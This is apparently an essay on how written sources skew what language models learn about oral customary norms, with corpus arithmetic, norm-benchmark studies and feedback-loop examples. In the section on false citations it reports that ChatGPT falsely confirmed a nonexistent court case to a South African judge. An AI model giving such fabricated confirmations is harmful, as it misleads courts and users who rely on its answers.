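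Developers usually judge the quality of text by training small models on it and testing them. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) did this with different kinds of English web page. Their corpus had 695 billion tokens from wikis and information sites, 314 billion from discussion forums and only 32 billion from interviews and speeches. Adding forum discussions or spoken text to a training mixture lowered the average score, while adding opinion, which includes blogs and sermons, raised it. The tests covered school science, general knowledge and common sense, but not customary rules such as those for dividing a dead man's cattle among his family, so a developer who relied on them could discard useful evidence about norms without noticing.

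### Forty pages and four hundred (an invented example)

The combined effect on each kind of text is a multiplication:

**weight in training = pages × survival rate × repetitions**

In this invented example, 40 web pages state a community's custody rule in codified form, and 400 informal pages describe what particular families did. All the pages are the same length.

| | Pages | Survival rate | Repetitions | Weight |
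|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codified | 40 | 80% | 3 | 96 |
| Informal | 400 | 10% | 1 | 40 |

Codified pages made up 9% of the original collection (40 of 440), 44% after filtering (32 of 72) and 71% after repetition (96 of 136). The change in the ratio of codified to informal pages depends only on their relative rates of survival and repetition. The ratio started at 0.1. Codified pages survived filtering eight times as often, and those that survived appeared in training three times as often, so the ratio became 0.1 × 8 × 3 = 2.4.

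Deduplication can reverse the result. If the 40 codified pages are ten copies each of four texts, deduplication leaves four pages, with a weight of 4 × 0.8 × 3 = 9.6. The informal pages are all different, so they still have a weight of 40, and the codified share is 19%. Even with five repetitions instead of three, it would be only 29%.

The formula measures how often each kind of text appears in training, not how much a model learns from it. A model eventually learns less from repeated text than it would from new text, though Myntti and colleagues cite experiments in which up to four passes over the same data worked almost as well as new data.

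The published counts for the Common Pile allow the same calculation with real documents. Kandpal and colleagues kept 97% of the 6.9 million documents in their main collection of court decisions and used each one once. They kept 13% of 51 million openly licensed web pages but used each one six times. Court decisions made up 12% of the two sources' combined documents before filtering, 50% after filtering and 14% after repetition. The percentages kept are not strictly comparable, because the web pages had to pass language and quality filters that the researchers did not apply to court decisions.

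Legal, government and patent text made up 16% of the whole corpus before filtering and 43% after, mostly because filtering discarded computer code, which had been by far the largest source. In the final training mixture, the share was only 8.5%, or 4.4% without patents. The researchers had trained small models on each source and gave more weight, through repetition, to the sources that did best on benchmarks, which reduced the share of official text. But this did little for accounts of family life, since research papers alone took up more than a quarter of the mixture.

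### Principles on paper

Some developers use written principles in post-training, and these can also come from official texts. Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude drew partly on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An oral norm can become one of these principles only if somebody writes it down.

Caputo (2024) points out in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* that the model also has to interpret the principles, and does so using what it learned in pretraining. A developer might add a principle about respecting local marriage customs to protect oral practice. But if the model learned about those customs mainly from handbooks, it may apply the handbook version.

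Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, thinks law can help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. Legal systems have long provided common rules for people who disagree about values. Laws are public, and people can contest them in court or campaign to change them. Courts also clarify what laws mean, one case at a time. In Hart's example, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers an ambulance or a pushchair. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds that people can agree on the right result in a case without agreeing on the reason.

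Caputo therefore suggests that a language model should generate examples of a principle in use, and that people should mark the ones that match their understanding of it. Developers could then look for results that people accept for different reasons. This is closer to arguing a case in the kgotla than to writing a legal code. Full judgments could also help in pretraining, since some, such as MM v MN, record disagreements about custom that a statute leaves out.

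Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares precedent with training data because judges and models both draw on patterns in past decisions. British India shows the danger in that comparison, because a judgment about one family there could become a precedent against others of its caste. Sargeant and Magnusson, in *Bias in Legal Data for Generative AI*, survey biases in case-law data and call for closer scrutiny of its use. Public consultation may not solve the problem. When Anthropic asked members of the public to help write a constitution, majority votes decided which principles went in, and a small community would usually lose such a vote.

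The objection is much stronger when developers treat law as evidence of what a community believes than when they use it to decide how a model should treat people. The Universal Declaration is a good reason for a chatbot to tell a wife that she has rights in her marriage, but it does not show what her husband's relatives will say when she claims them.

### The missing measurement

No study appears to have measured how much training text states a community's codified norms and how much describes what its members do. The 71% in the invented example could be far too high or too low for a real community. Researchers could measure the actual share with existing tools, at least for open corpora.

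Researchers could start with one community and one question, such as who keeps the children when a Kgatla man has not paid bogadi, and search for relevant pages in Setswana and English. FineWeb2 is available before and after filtering, and pages in the corpus that Myntti and colleagues used are labelled as wikis, forums, interviews and other types. *Organize the Web* (2025) provides software that sorts pages by topic and format.

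Automatic labels would not be enough, because a news story can quote both a statute and an ordinary person, and the classifier in the AAL study was most often wrong where it was most confident. Kgatla readers would have to mark which passages state a rule and which report what someone did. The researchers would then count the passages before filtering, after filtering and after repetition. They could measure a 10% survival rate among 400 informal pages to within about 3 percentage points, and an 80% rate among 40 codified pages to within about 12 points, which is precise enough to tell the two rates apart.

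They would also need evidence from outside the corpus, such as interviews or records of recent hearings, because no ratio is correct in itself. If Kgatla courts nearly always followed the stated rule, a corpus full of handbooks would do little harm on this question. The researchers could also filter two versions of the same account of a dispute, one as someone told it and one rewritten as an encyclopaedia entry, to separate the effect of style from that of subject.

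## What models get right and wrong about orally transmitted norms

Researchers who can't see a model's training corpus can still compare its answers about a community's norms with those of community members. The best results so far concern norms that hardly anyone learns from a book, such as whether it is acceptable to cry on a bus.

### Laughing at a job interview

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings from 555 Americans. The survey combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. Each participant rated how appropriate 50 of them were, from 0 to 9. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating of every scenario.

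The estimates explained 89% of the variation in the average ratings and missed them by 0.68 points on average. Each of the 555 participants missed by more. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 96% of the participants.

The comparison with individuals favours the models, because the models estimated the average while the participants gave their own views. Someone who rates crying on a bus at 3 when the average is 5 may know that other people mind it less. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings are largely reports of a shared norm. The 89% figure doesn't depend on this dispute and is good evidence that a model can learn norms that nobody has codified.

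GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, while the participants rated it 6.43. The researchers suspect that the participants pictured a congregation reading hymns and prayers, while the model treated it as someone reading privately during a service. The models also tended to err in the same direction, so asking several of them would not reliably expose a mistake.

Americans may not codify these norms, but they often write about them in advice columns, novels and complaints about other passengers. The result might therefore not extend to societies that produce less text. A year later, three of the same researchers tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They took a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios, and asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude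 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

Within a society, the models' estimates followed the ratings quite well. The average correlation was between 0.86 and 0.91 for Western societies, depending on the model, and between 0.76 and 0.79 for the 16 African ones. But the models were poor at telling societies apart, and estimated the differences between them at less than half their measured size. Across the 90 societies, the correlation between estimates and ratings for a given scenario averaged only 0.23 to 0.33.

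These results are compatible because much of everyday etiquette is similar everywhere. People in most places find laughing at a party more acceptable than laughing at a funeral. A model that gave all 90 societies the same ratings could score well within each society while capturing none of the differences between them. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models recovered the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

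The models also did worse against individual respondents than in the American study. Eriksson and colleagues found that, in the average society, GPT-5's estimates were closer to the mean ratings than 55% of respondents' own ratings were. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 82%, but its result ranged from 17% in one society to 99% in another.

The models did best with behaviours that people condemn as vulgar. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, compared with 0.07 for talking. The researchers suggest that people may write more explicitly about such cultural differences. If so, the models missed the differences that people don't think to write about. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, so this explanation is still a guess.

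Most of the models had trouble identifying how norms had changed. Ratings from 2000 to 2003 were also available for 26 societies and 120 scenarios. Guessing that every norm had loosened since then would have given the right direction in 56% of the scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were right in 46% to 52%, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the simple guess, with 65%. The two surveys questioned different people, so part of the measured change may not be real. But the result suggests that models would also be slow to reflect a change like the new Kgatla rule on sharing cattle equally between sons.

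Newer models were not clearly better. GPT-5.4 was slightly worse than GPT-5 at matching the differences between societies, but only GPT-5 reasoned before answering in this study. All four models are older than the best current ones.

This survey is the broadest evidence available, but it provides little evidence about communities that pass on their norms orally. About 70% of the respondents were students, their average age was 28, and nearly all answered online. A model could predict how students in Botswana feel about using a phone in a restaurant and still be unable to describe how a headman decides who keeps the children.

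### Sixty-five Yorùbá questions

*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the norms that matter here. It tests rules and taboos about respect, food, kingship, oaths, pregnancy and death among the Yorùbá, who live mainly in south-western Nigeria. In one question, a man called Ade is sitting in a chair when an elder enters without greeting him. The possible answers are that Ade must greet the elder at once, may wait, or must stay silent until the elder acknowledges him. The correct answer is the first.

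Local experts wrote the scenarios. For each one, the researchers removed the cultural details and asked a chatbot what someone should do, which gave them a common-sense answer that ignores Yorùbá culture. They wrote the remaining option by mixing related customs with invented details. All 65 questions exist in English and Yorùbá.

| Model | Correct in English | Correct in Yorùbá | Invented custom chosen in Yorùbá |
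|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.46% | 89.23% | 9.23% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.38% | 89.23% | 7.69% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.94% | 52.31% | 38.46% |

Llama lost much of its accuracy, but its score of 52.31% was still clearly better than guessing, although Gali and colleagues describe it as "barely above random chance". With three options, someone who guessed would get about 33%, or 22 of the 65. Llama got 34 right, which would happen by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

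GPT-5's decline is much less certain than the percentages suggest. It answered 64 questions correctly in English and 58 in Yorùbá. By the usual test, that difference is barely statistically significant if the one question it missed in English was also among the seven it missed in Yorùbá, and falls just short of significance otherwise.

The order of the options could also affect the scores. Gali and colleagues say that the correct answer is "placed first" when a question is written, and they don't mention shuffling the options. If the correct answer always stayed first, a model that tends to choose A would have scored well without knowing anything about the Yorùbá. The order probably varied at least sometimes, because the correct answer seems to be third in another question printed in the paper, about greeting a wife who is sitting down. But Gali and colleagues don't report what the order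 was overall, or whether changing it affected the scores.

In its mistakes in Yorùbá, Llama chose the invented custom 25 times and the common-sense answer only 6 times. It seems to have favored answers that sounded Yorùbá without being able to distinguish real customs from invented ones. This is a serious failure, but it isn't written-source bias, because nobody had ever written the invented customs down as rules.

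GPT-5 scored 64 out of 65 in English, so the test cannot show how it would handle harder cases. Ade's obligation may be one of the easier cases, because a model could work out the answer knowing only that West African societies generally respect elders.

### Choosing an answer and explaining it

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* tested eight models in English, in Igbo and in a mixture of the two. Its 296 questions, based on Igbo community sources and checked by native speakers, cover kinship, food, funerals, festivals, proverbs and etiquette. Each question had a multiple-choice version with four options and an open version in which the model had to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

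An Igbo linguist rated the explanations for 59 of the questions. On those questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the correct option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its explanations were fully correct. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 87.0% and 2.3%. None of the other six models explained more than 4.5% correctly.

One reason for the gap is that a model can choose correctly by eliminating the other options. The incorrect options included Western assumptions, customs of other ethnic groups and generalisations about Africa. For example, one question concerned a proverb meaning that people share resources first by extended family and then within each household. An incorrect option called for strictly equal individual portions "to promote absolute egalitarianism", an idea that seems unlikely in an Igbo proverb. A model that can rule out two of the four options in every question, and guesses between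 the other two, will score 50% on average. If it can rule out all three incorrect options in half of the questions and two in the rest, it will average 75%, possibly without being able to explain any of the customs.

The answer options also supply facts that the model would otherwise have to produce. Another question asked how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five parts. When four interpretations are listed, the model only has to choose the right one. Without them, it has to retrieve that interpretation from everything it has learned about kola nuts, the number five and Igbo hospitality, and then put it in a sensible context. A weak association may be enough to choose the right interpretation but not to produce it.

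People also recognise things they can't explain, and the articulation study found that some concepts are hard to pass on in words. But a Tswana aunt who knows a good husband when she sees one can judge a new case without a list of possible answers. A model that needs the list would be of little use for ordinary questions, because users don't usually supply options that include the correct answer.

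The size of the gap is uncertain because a single linguist rated all the explanations, and gave every response the same score for accuracy as for richness of detail. An explanation can't be rich if it is wrong, as the Igbo study argues, but an accurate one can be brief, and should then score higher for accuracy than for richness. The linguist may therefore have given full marks for accuracy only to detailed answers, in which case 2.3% understates how often GPT-4o mini was right. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the other models' explanations much higher scores and hardly agreed with the linguist about accuracy. The study treats this as a failure of the automated rater, but only a second human rater could show how much of the disagreement came from the linguist's strictness.

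Four of the eight models in this study scored significantly lower after the researchers shuffled the options. They tried only one other order, so the total effect could be larger.

In the study, models also answered as people from two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi, and their scores differed by at most 0.6 points between the two. The correct option was the same for both states, so a model with excellent local knowledge would have produced the same result. The small difference therefore doesn't show that the models fail to account for regional variation.

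The best models of late 2026 would probably explain many more of these customs correctly than Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, which are much less capable. A large gap between choosing and explaining would still matter for people who use smaller, cheaper models.

### Does it help to ask in the community's own language?

Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell by almost two-fifths when the questions were in Yorùbá, and in the Igbo study LLaMA 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 99.0% in English to 46.1% in Igbo. These drops could mean that the models learned the customs only from English texts, or that they process Yorùbá and Igbo poorly.

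The explanations in the Igbo study help separate these possibilities. For six of the eight models, factual accuracy did not change significantly between English questions and the mixed English–Igbo version, while grammar and fluency got worse for most of them. Accuracy was already so low in English that it had little room to fall. However, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more accurate explanations in Igbo, averaging 0.78 out of 2, compared with 0.24 in English.

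Eriksson and colleagues also questioned the models in local languages for 16 societies, including Kinyarwanda for Rwanda. The models' answers came slightly closer to the survey averages than they had in English and matched the differences between societies somewhat better. Most of these languages have plenty of text online, though, so the result may not carry over to Yorùbá or Igbo.

Rathore's study of Claude Sonnet and Gemini appears to contradict this, since regional-language prompts made their Indian stories less faithful by up to 27 "percentage points". The points measure a drop in cosine similarity, not the share of a story that the model got wrong. Rathore used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, and measured how closely the list for a model's story pointed in the same direction as the average for a set of reference texts. A similarity of 1 means the directions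 are the same. For the Bengali folk tales, it fell from 0.665 with English prompts to 0.393 with Bengali ones. It fell from 0.730 to 0.468 for the Rajasthani epic, and by less for Tamil, from 0.616 to 0.504.

All the reference texts were in English, and the program had learned mostly from English and other languages with plenty of text. A faithful story in Bengali might therefore have scored lower than the same story in English. Rathore acknowledges that this probably exaggerates the effect. Researchers could check this by translating the models' Bengali stories into English before comparing them, or by scoring a Bengali storyteller's own version the same way. The study also used only 54 stories and included no significance tests.

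The reference texts can also introduce written-source bias into the test itself. The Bengali ones came from Lal Behari Day's *Folk-Tales of Bengal*, published in English in 1883. The study treats this book as the authentic tradition, so a model could lose points for reproducing a different version that Bengali grandmothers tell now.

### Facts that drop out of stories

People sometimes ask a chatbot for a wedding speech, a school play or a story about life in their grandparents' village, and the norms are then part of the background rather than the subject of a factual question.

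In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) collected 540 stories from six models, set among different communities in India. They recruited 108 people from 71 regions who knew the local culture and language to mark misrepresentations. These readers found at least one in 88% of the stories. In an earlier part of the project, which examined stories by GPT-4, participants objected to a misplaced wedding ritual. They also objected to khakhra being served as a freshly cooked breakfast, since people usually buy this crisp Gujarati snack ready to eat.

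The researchers then turned the marked passages into separate questions. The models answered 76.9% of these correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. Bhagat and colleagues conclude that the models had the knowledge to avoid most of the misrepresentations but failed to apply it.

The 88% alone would not support that conclusion, because a story has many details. If a model got each of eight cultural details right 77% of the time, independently, 88% of its stories would still contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.77⁸ ≈ 0.88). The better evidence is that models could answer most of the questions, even though the questions came from passages where models had gone wrong. But those passages came from six models' stories, so the average does not show how often a model could answer a question based on its own mistake. The readers also marked clichés, bad grammar and gaps in logic, which may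 have little to do with whether a model can answer questions about a custom.

Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Knowing Is Not Telling*, studied nine communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border, such as the people known as Hani in China and Akha in Thailand. They asked GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a yes-or-no question about a connection across the border and, separately, an open question about the same subject. In one case, a model confirmed that the Hani and the Akha share a culture, but denied any connection across the border when asked to describe that culture.

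Such flat contradictions were less common than answers that mentioned the connection as an afterthought, described the community only as a Chinese minority, or reduced its identity to an official category. The researchers found at least one of these patterns in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's Chinese ones.

Another model scored each open answer from 4 to 12 for how well it represented the community's life across the border. Nine people with ties to the communities and training in ethnology scored a sample and mostly agreed with the model's scores. Answers averaged 8.50 when the answering model had confirmed the relevant fact and 8.35 when it had not, which suggests that missing facts were not the cause. Sun and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and again found no significant difference.

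This suggests that missing data is not the whole cause, but a yes-or-no question is a weak test of knowledge. The researchers asked about connections they had already documented, so "yes" was presumably the right answer to most of the questions. A model that tends to agree would pass without knowing anything. Swapping the order of "yes" and "no" hardly changed the answers, but this doesn't rule out a tendency to agree. Asking the same models about connections that don't exist would test for that tendency.

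Even if the models had learned the facts, written sources could still affect how they describe a group. In the 1950s, Chinese officials sorted the country's population into what became 56 recognised ethnic groups. If a hundred documents describe the Hani as one of the 56 and five describe their relatives in Thailand, the Akha, a model may learn the connection well enough to confirm it but still describe the Hani as the hundred documents do. Sun and colleagues mention official and encyclopaedic sources as a possible cause, along with post-training, but their study could not separate the two. Developers who found this failure might add more documents about the Akha, but the result depends on the proportion of documents that take the official view.

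### Caste in 7,200 stories

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 Turbo for 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. In half the prompts, they asked it to mention caste where relevant. They compared the stories with population figures.

The stories heavily over-represented the General castes, an official category for people outside the groups that qualify for affirmative action. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, these castes appeared 54 percentage points more often than their share of the population, and even the smallest excess, in Odisha, was 34 points. When the researchers asked for "another" or "a different" story, the excess shrank in some states and turned into a shortage in others. Hindus were also over-represented everywhere, and asking for variety made little difference except in Odisha.

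Seth and colleagues doubt that the training data alone explains this. They argue that a model favouring the most likely continuation can turn a modest majority in its data into near-total dominance in its output, as in Dennison's example of pizza and biriyani. But they did not know how often each group appeared in GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so they couldn't measure how much the model had amplified the majority.

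Marriage between castes is still taboo in many Indian families, but it was considerably more common in GPT-4 Turbo's wedding stories than in reality. The rate was close to what one would get by choosing each partner's caste at random. For example, if three groups make up 30%, 45% and 25% of a population, two people chosen at random would belong to different groups 64.5% of the time (1 − 0.30² − 0.45² − 0.25² = 0.645). GPT-4 Turbo seems to have chosen the bride's and groom's castes separately, without applying the norm of marrying within one's caste.

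Written scripture is an unlikely explanation, since the shastras generally prefer marriage within a class and would push the stories toward such marriages. The model may have learned from novels, films and journalism, in which a couple who defy their families make a better plot, or post-training may have taught it to write about tolerance. When Seth and colleagues asked for a different story, words such as "acceptance" and "barriers" became more prominent. Stories are also an uncertain guide to what a model would say about a norm. GPT-4 Turbo might well have described the taboo correctly if asked directly whether a Rajput family would accept a Dalit son-in-law.

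### A test that sets text against practice

A model can misdescribe a norm because it has little information about the community, processes the language poorly, defaults to Western habits or makes the account a better story. These causes are distinct from written-source bias, which a test can detect only if it includes cases where the written rule and the practice differ.

None of the tests described above was designed around such cases. The incorrect options in the Yorùbá test are common-sense answers and invented customs, and those in the Igbo test are Western, pan-African or borrowed from other ethnic groups. Neither test uses the rule that a statute or handbook gives for the community as an incorrect option. The study of border communities comes closest, because it compares an official classification with ties that cross it, but it examines how models describe an identity rather than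 what they say people must do.

The existing tests may even reward the codified version. An expert who writes that a junior must always greet a senior first is stating a rule, much as Tswana elders do when they say that bogadi secures a man's children. If Yorùbá families in practice excuse a junior who is ill or has quarrelled with the elder, a model that hasn't learned these exceptions could still get full marks. The Igbo study also changed or removed any question on which native speakers could not agree. This is sensible for a test that needs one correct answer per question, but it removes many of the norms people argue about.

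A better test would start with documented conflicts, such as the Tswana custody decisions that depended on the father's behaviour rather than on bogadi. Researchers would need recent hearings and interviews to find out what the courts do now, and should include women and young men as well as elders. They should also prefer cases that have never appeared online, since a model may have memorised the published ones.

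The question "Does a Tsonga husband need his first wife's consent?" has a correct answer in South African law and possibly a different one in a particular family. Its wording should therefore make clear which answer is wanted, for instance by describing a family, a dispute and a place and asking what the relatives would probably decide.

In a hypothetical example, researchers write 60 questions on which the written rule and the practice differ, and 60 on which they agree. Members of the community classify each of the models' answers to the first 60 as following the practised rule, following the written rule, or making one of two kinds of unrelated mistake.

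| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct where text and practice agree | 54 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Correct where they differ | 24 of 60 | 24 of 60 |
| Gave the written rule instead | 27 | 12 |
| Gave another community's rule | 5 | 12 |
| Gave a general or Western answer | 4 | 12 |

Both models are right in 40% of the cases in which text and practice differ, so their accuracy on these cases does not distinguish them. But 27 of Model A's 36 mistakes follow the written rule, whereas Model B's mistakes are evenly spread. Model A's share is 75%, with a margin of error of about 14 points, which is clearly above the 33% expected if mistakes were spread evenly. Model A also does very well when the text matches the practice. It has learned the written rules and applies them even where practice differs, while Model B has learned little about the community.

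The written rule might also be the answer that any outsider would guess. To check this, the researchers could ask the same questions of people who have never heard of the community. If most of them also give the written rule, Model A may be relying on common sense rather than on statutes and handbooks.

Follow-up questions would show how to fix Model A. The researchers could ask it separately about the handbook's rule and about what families do. If it can describe both, it is giving the written rule by default, and an instruction to mention local variation might be enough. If it can describe only the handbook's rule, it needs better sources. The questions should be open, since the model could pick a practice from a list of options that it could not have described without the list.

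Even then, the test would show only that a model's answers resemble the written sources. To find out whether those sources cause the mistakes, researchers could train one copy of a small open model further on handbooks and statutes about the community, and another on an equal amount of text from hearings and family accounts. If the first copy gives the written rule more often than the second, the difference comes from the kind of text. The researchers could then vary the mix of the two kinds of text to see how much testimony it takes to change the answers.

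The test should keep the questions on which community members disagree. In the invented custody disputes, for example, a father wants to know how strong his claim is. A good answer would be that the mother's family usually keeps the children when the father has not paid, followed by a question about whether he has been supporting them. Neither "the mother's family" nor "practice varies" would be a good answer on its own.

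## Whether a model's version can displace the practice it describes

In 1969 the Rolong ignored three laws that their own chief had announced, so a chatbot's mistake about Tswana custom will not change the custom unless somebody acts on it. A father might drop his claim to his children because of the mistake, a magistrate might copy it into a judgment, a claimant might word her case to match it, or developers might train a later model on it.

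### Asking a chatbot instead of an elder

In the Aeon essay, Dennison cites a September 2025 study of ChatGPT use in which about half of queries asked for practical guidance or information. He also cites a finding that Google users in the United States were less likely to click on a search result when an AI summary appeared beside it. So people consult AI about practical matters, and many stop at its answer. But these figures don't show how many of the questions people would otherwise have asked an aunt. For example, a young woman who has moved to Johannesburg may ask a chatbot about lobolo because she has no aunt nearby.

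The invented custody disputes show how private questions could change a practice. In the later 20 cases, 12 fathers had supported their children without paying bridewealth, and the elders gave 10 of them the children. Suppose that half of the 12 had first asked a chatbot, which told them that the children belong to the mother's family when bridewealth is unpaid. These six never go to the elders. The other six do, and five win. The mother's family now keeps the children in 13 of the 20 cases instead of 8. The chatbot's rule matches the outcome in 65% of cases instead of 40% because six fathers believed it and dropped their claims, even though no elder has changed his mind.

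Much depends on whether anyone corrects the mistake. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues of Rogers' paradox. Copying takes less effort than finding things out for yourself, but a population with many copiers may do no better on average, because they repeat outdated information when conditions change. The paradox remained when Collins and colleagues added an AI system that tracked the population's average, but it disappeared when people could relearn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

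Some customs have this kind of check. If a groom brings the wrong gift on a chatbot's advice, his in-laws will soon tell him. But the six fathers who gave up never learn that they would probably have won, and neither does a widow who doesn't ask for a field because a chatbot told her that custom gives her none. Correction should therefore work better for gifts and greetings than for claims that people abandon.

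People may also stop learning the norms for themselves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines a widely shared theoretical model in which reliance on AI erodes the common stock of knowledge. In that model, the stock collapses only if people sharply cut their own effort in response to AI and the AI is precise enough. Below that level of precision, more precise AI brings gains. It is unclear whether people would cut their effort that sharply when learning customs. People go to weddings and funerals for reasons other than learning the rules, so they would still see many norms in use even if they asked a chatbot first.

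### False citations in disputes about custom

Lawyers have already brought AI's mistakes into cases that involve custom. The Wamba Wemba people of south-eastern Australia applied for native title, legal recognition of the land rights that Indigenous people hold under their own laws and customs. According to LSJ's *Supervising the use of generative AI in legal practice*, their solicitors filed two documents with footnotes citing anthropological and historical reports. The court asked a research service to produce the reports, and it found that most did not exist or were cited incorrectly.

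In *Murray on behalf of the Wamba Wemba Native Title Claim Group*, the judge, Murphy (2025), made the solicitors personally pay the costs that the fabricated citations had caused the other parties. Lawyers Weekly's *Melbourne firm submits AI fabricated citations* reports that a junior solicitor had taken the citations from Google Scholar without checking them against the documents in the firm's office. The judge attributed the error mainly to a failure to verify a search tool's output, along with poor supervision.

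In South Africa, a man named Mavundla challenged a government decision in a dispute over traditional leadership in KwaZulu-Natal. Only two of the nine authorities his lawyers cited were genuine, according to TechCentral's *South African lawyers learn hard lesson in AI fiction* (2025). The law firm Michalsons reports that the judge asked ChatGPT about one of the false cases and got a false confirmation that it existed. The Federal Court of Australia warns of this problem in its practice note on AI.

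Neither case shows a court adopting a false account of a custom. The mistakes were in citations, which people could look up. If ChatGPT had instead written that a certain clan's chieftaincy passes to the eldest son of the first wife, there might have been no database to check this against, and it might have been true of a neighbouring clan. The other side would have needed a witness who knew the clan's actual custom. Courts' having caught false citations is therefore weak evidence that they would catch a false account of a custom.

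### A proposal to codify custom for AI

Ubanyionwu, the Nigerian law professor who wants AI to document custom, also wants customary courts to use it deliberately. He calls codification a "crucial first step", because AI systems need structured data and unwritten custom is fragmented. Committees of lawyers, traditional leaders and community representatives would consult each community and write down its customs as statutes or guidelines. AI could then look for patterns in past judgments, draft preliminary judgments and help assess whether a custom meets the courts' standard of natural justice. Traditional leaders would learn to use the software and still interpret culturally sensitive matters.

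Some of Ubanyionwu's reasons are strong. Elders die without passing on what they know, cases can take years, and people in remote areas struggle to reach a court. But he also wants judgments to be uniform across regions, much as Jones did when he asked for a digest of Hindu law. The committees would have to choose one version of each custom or write down many. He wants a "uniform set of laws" partly so that software can use it, but that is a poor reason to settle a disagreement between two villages.

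A draft judgment could also carry more weight than he intends. If a busy customary court accepted most drafts with few changes, the codified rule would decide cases even though a traditional leader had signed the judgments. This is speculation for now. Ubanyionwu mentions pilot projects to record and analyse customary courts' judgments, but describes the use of AI in customary law as "largely theoretical and experimental". Many of the rural areas where custom matters most also lack electricity or internet access.

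### Machine-written pages

AI-written text can reach later models through the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. They ran AI detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019, and corrected for false alarms using the detectors' results on pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text.

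The distribution of AI text across the web matters for custom because such text is most common where a family might publish its own account of a dispute. AI had written or edited text on about 6% of .gov and .edu pages, compared with 29.5% of .com pages. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and 11.6% on the most central ones.

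These figures are limited evidence about oral norms. A grandmother's story would count as AI-edited if a chatbot had revised it for her. The .gov category is mostly American sites, and the 17% combines every language except English, so it is weak evidence about Setswana.

Small-language editions of Wikipedia may be more exposed to poor machine translation. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that volunteers working on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. It also reported that the manager of the Greenlandic edition had deleted almost everything in it because nearly all the articles came from people who did not speak the language. Larger editions have more volunteers to catch bad translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reports that editors restricted a number of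 contributors who were paid to translate articles with AI, after finding unsourced sentences and paragraphs based on unrelated material.

If someone machine-translates an English article about marriage into a small language, a later model may learn the English account as if a native speaker had written it. The volunteers' estimates cover articles on every subject, so they don't show how many describe customs. Wikipedia also supplies only a small part of FineWeb2's text in most small languages.

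A machine-written page can change a chatbot's answers even if no developer trains on it, because chatbots search the web. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model answered a question ten times from a set of real web pages, then expanded one of its answers into an article, which was added to the pool of pages for the next round. In the most realistic version, with GPT-5.2 Chat, about three-quarters of the questions ended in "collapse", where all ten answers named the same things or paraphrased one another. The models cited their own articles more often than the other pages, even when the researchers controlled for quality.

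No new human-written pages appeared during these simulations, so the real web should change more slowly. Many of the questions were about the best product or restaurant, not about norms. When Druck and Smith ran the same question about video streamers nine times, different names survived each time. A similar process could leave a community with one account of its custody rule, but not always the codified one.

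### A feedback loop in numbers (an invented example)

In this invented example, half of what people write about a community's custody rule states the codified version. AI writes 40% of all new text on the subject. The model states the codified version 1.4 times as often as its corpus does, an excess like the one in Dennison's example of pizza and biriyani. Developers train each new model only on text written since the last one. If x is the codified share of one corpus, the share in the next is:

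**x(next) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.4x = 0.3 + 0.56x**

The share of text that agrees with the codified version rises from 50% to 58%, 62% and 65%, and settles near 68% (0.3 ÷ 0.44). It goes no higher because people still write 60% of the text, and half of what they write disagrees with that version. About 95% of the model's answers give the codified version (1.4 × 68%). Someone who asked the chatbot would therefore rarely hear of any disagreement with the handbook, even though someone who read widely would find it in almost a third of the text.

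The share rises because the codified version is more common in the model's output than in its corpus, so AI-written text alone would not cause the rise. If the codified version were equally common in both, the share would stay at 50%, however much text the model wrote. If post-training taught the model to mention other practices, and the codified version were only 0.8 times as common in its output as in its corpus, the share would fall to 44%. The share would rise less, settling near 54%, if AI wrote only 17% of the new text. It would also rise less, settling near 56%, if half of every corpus were still the original human writing.

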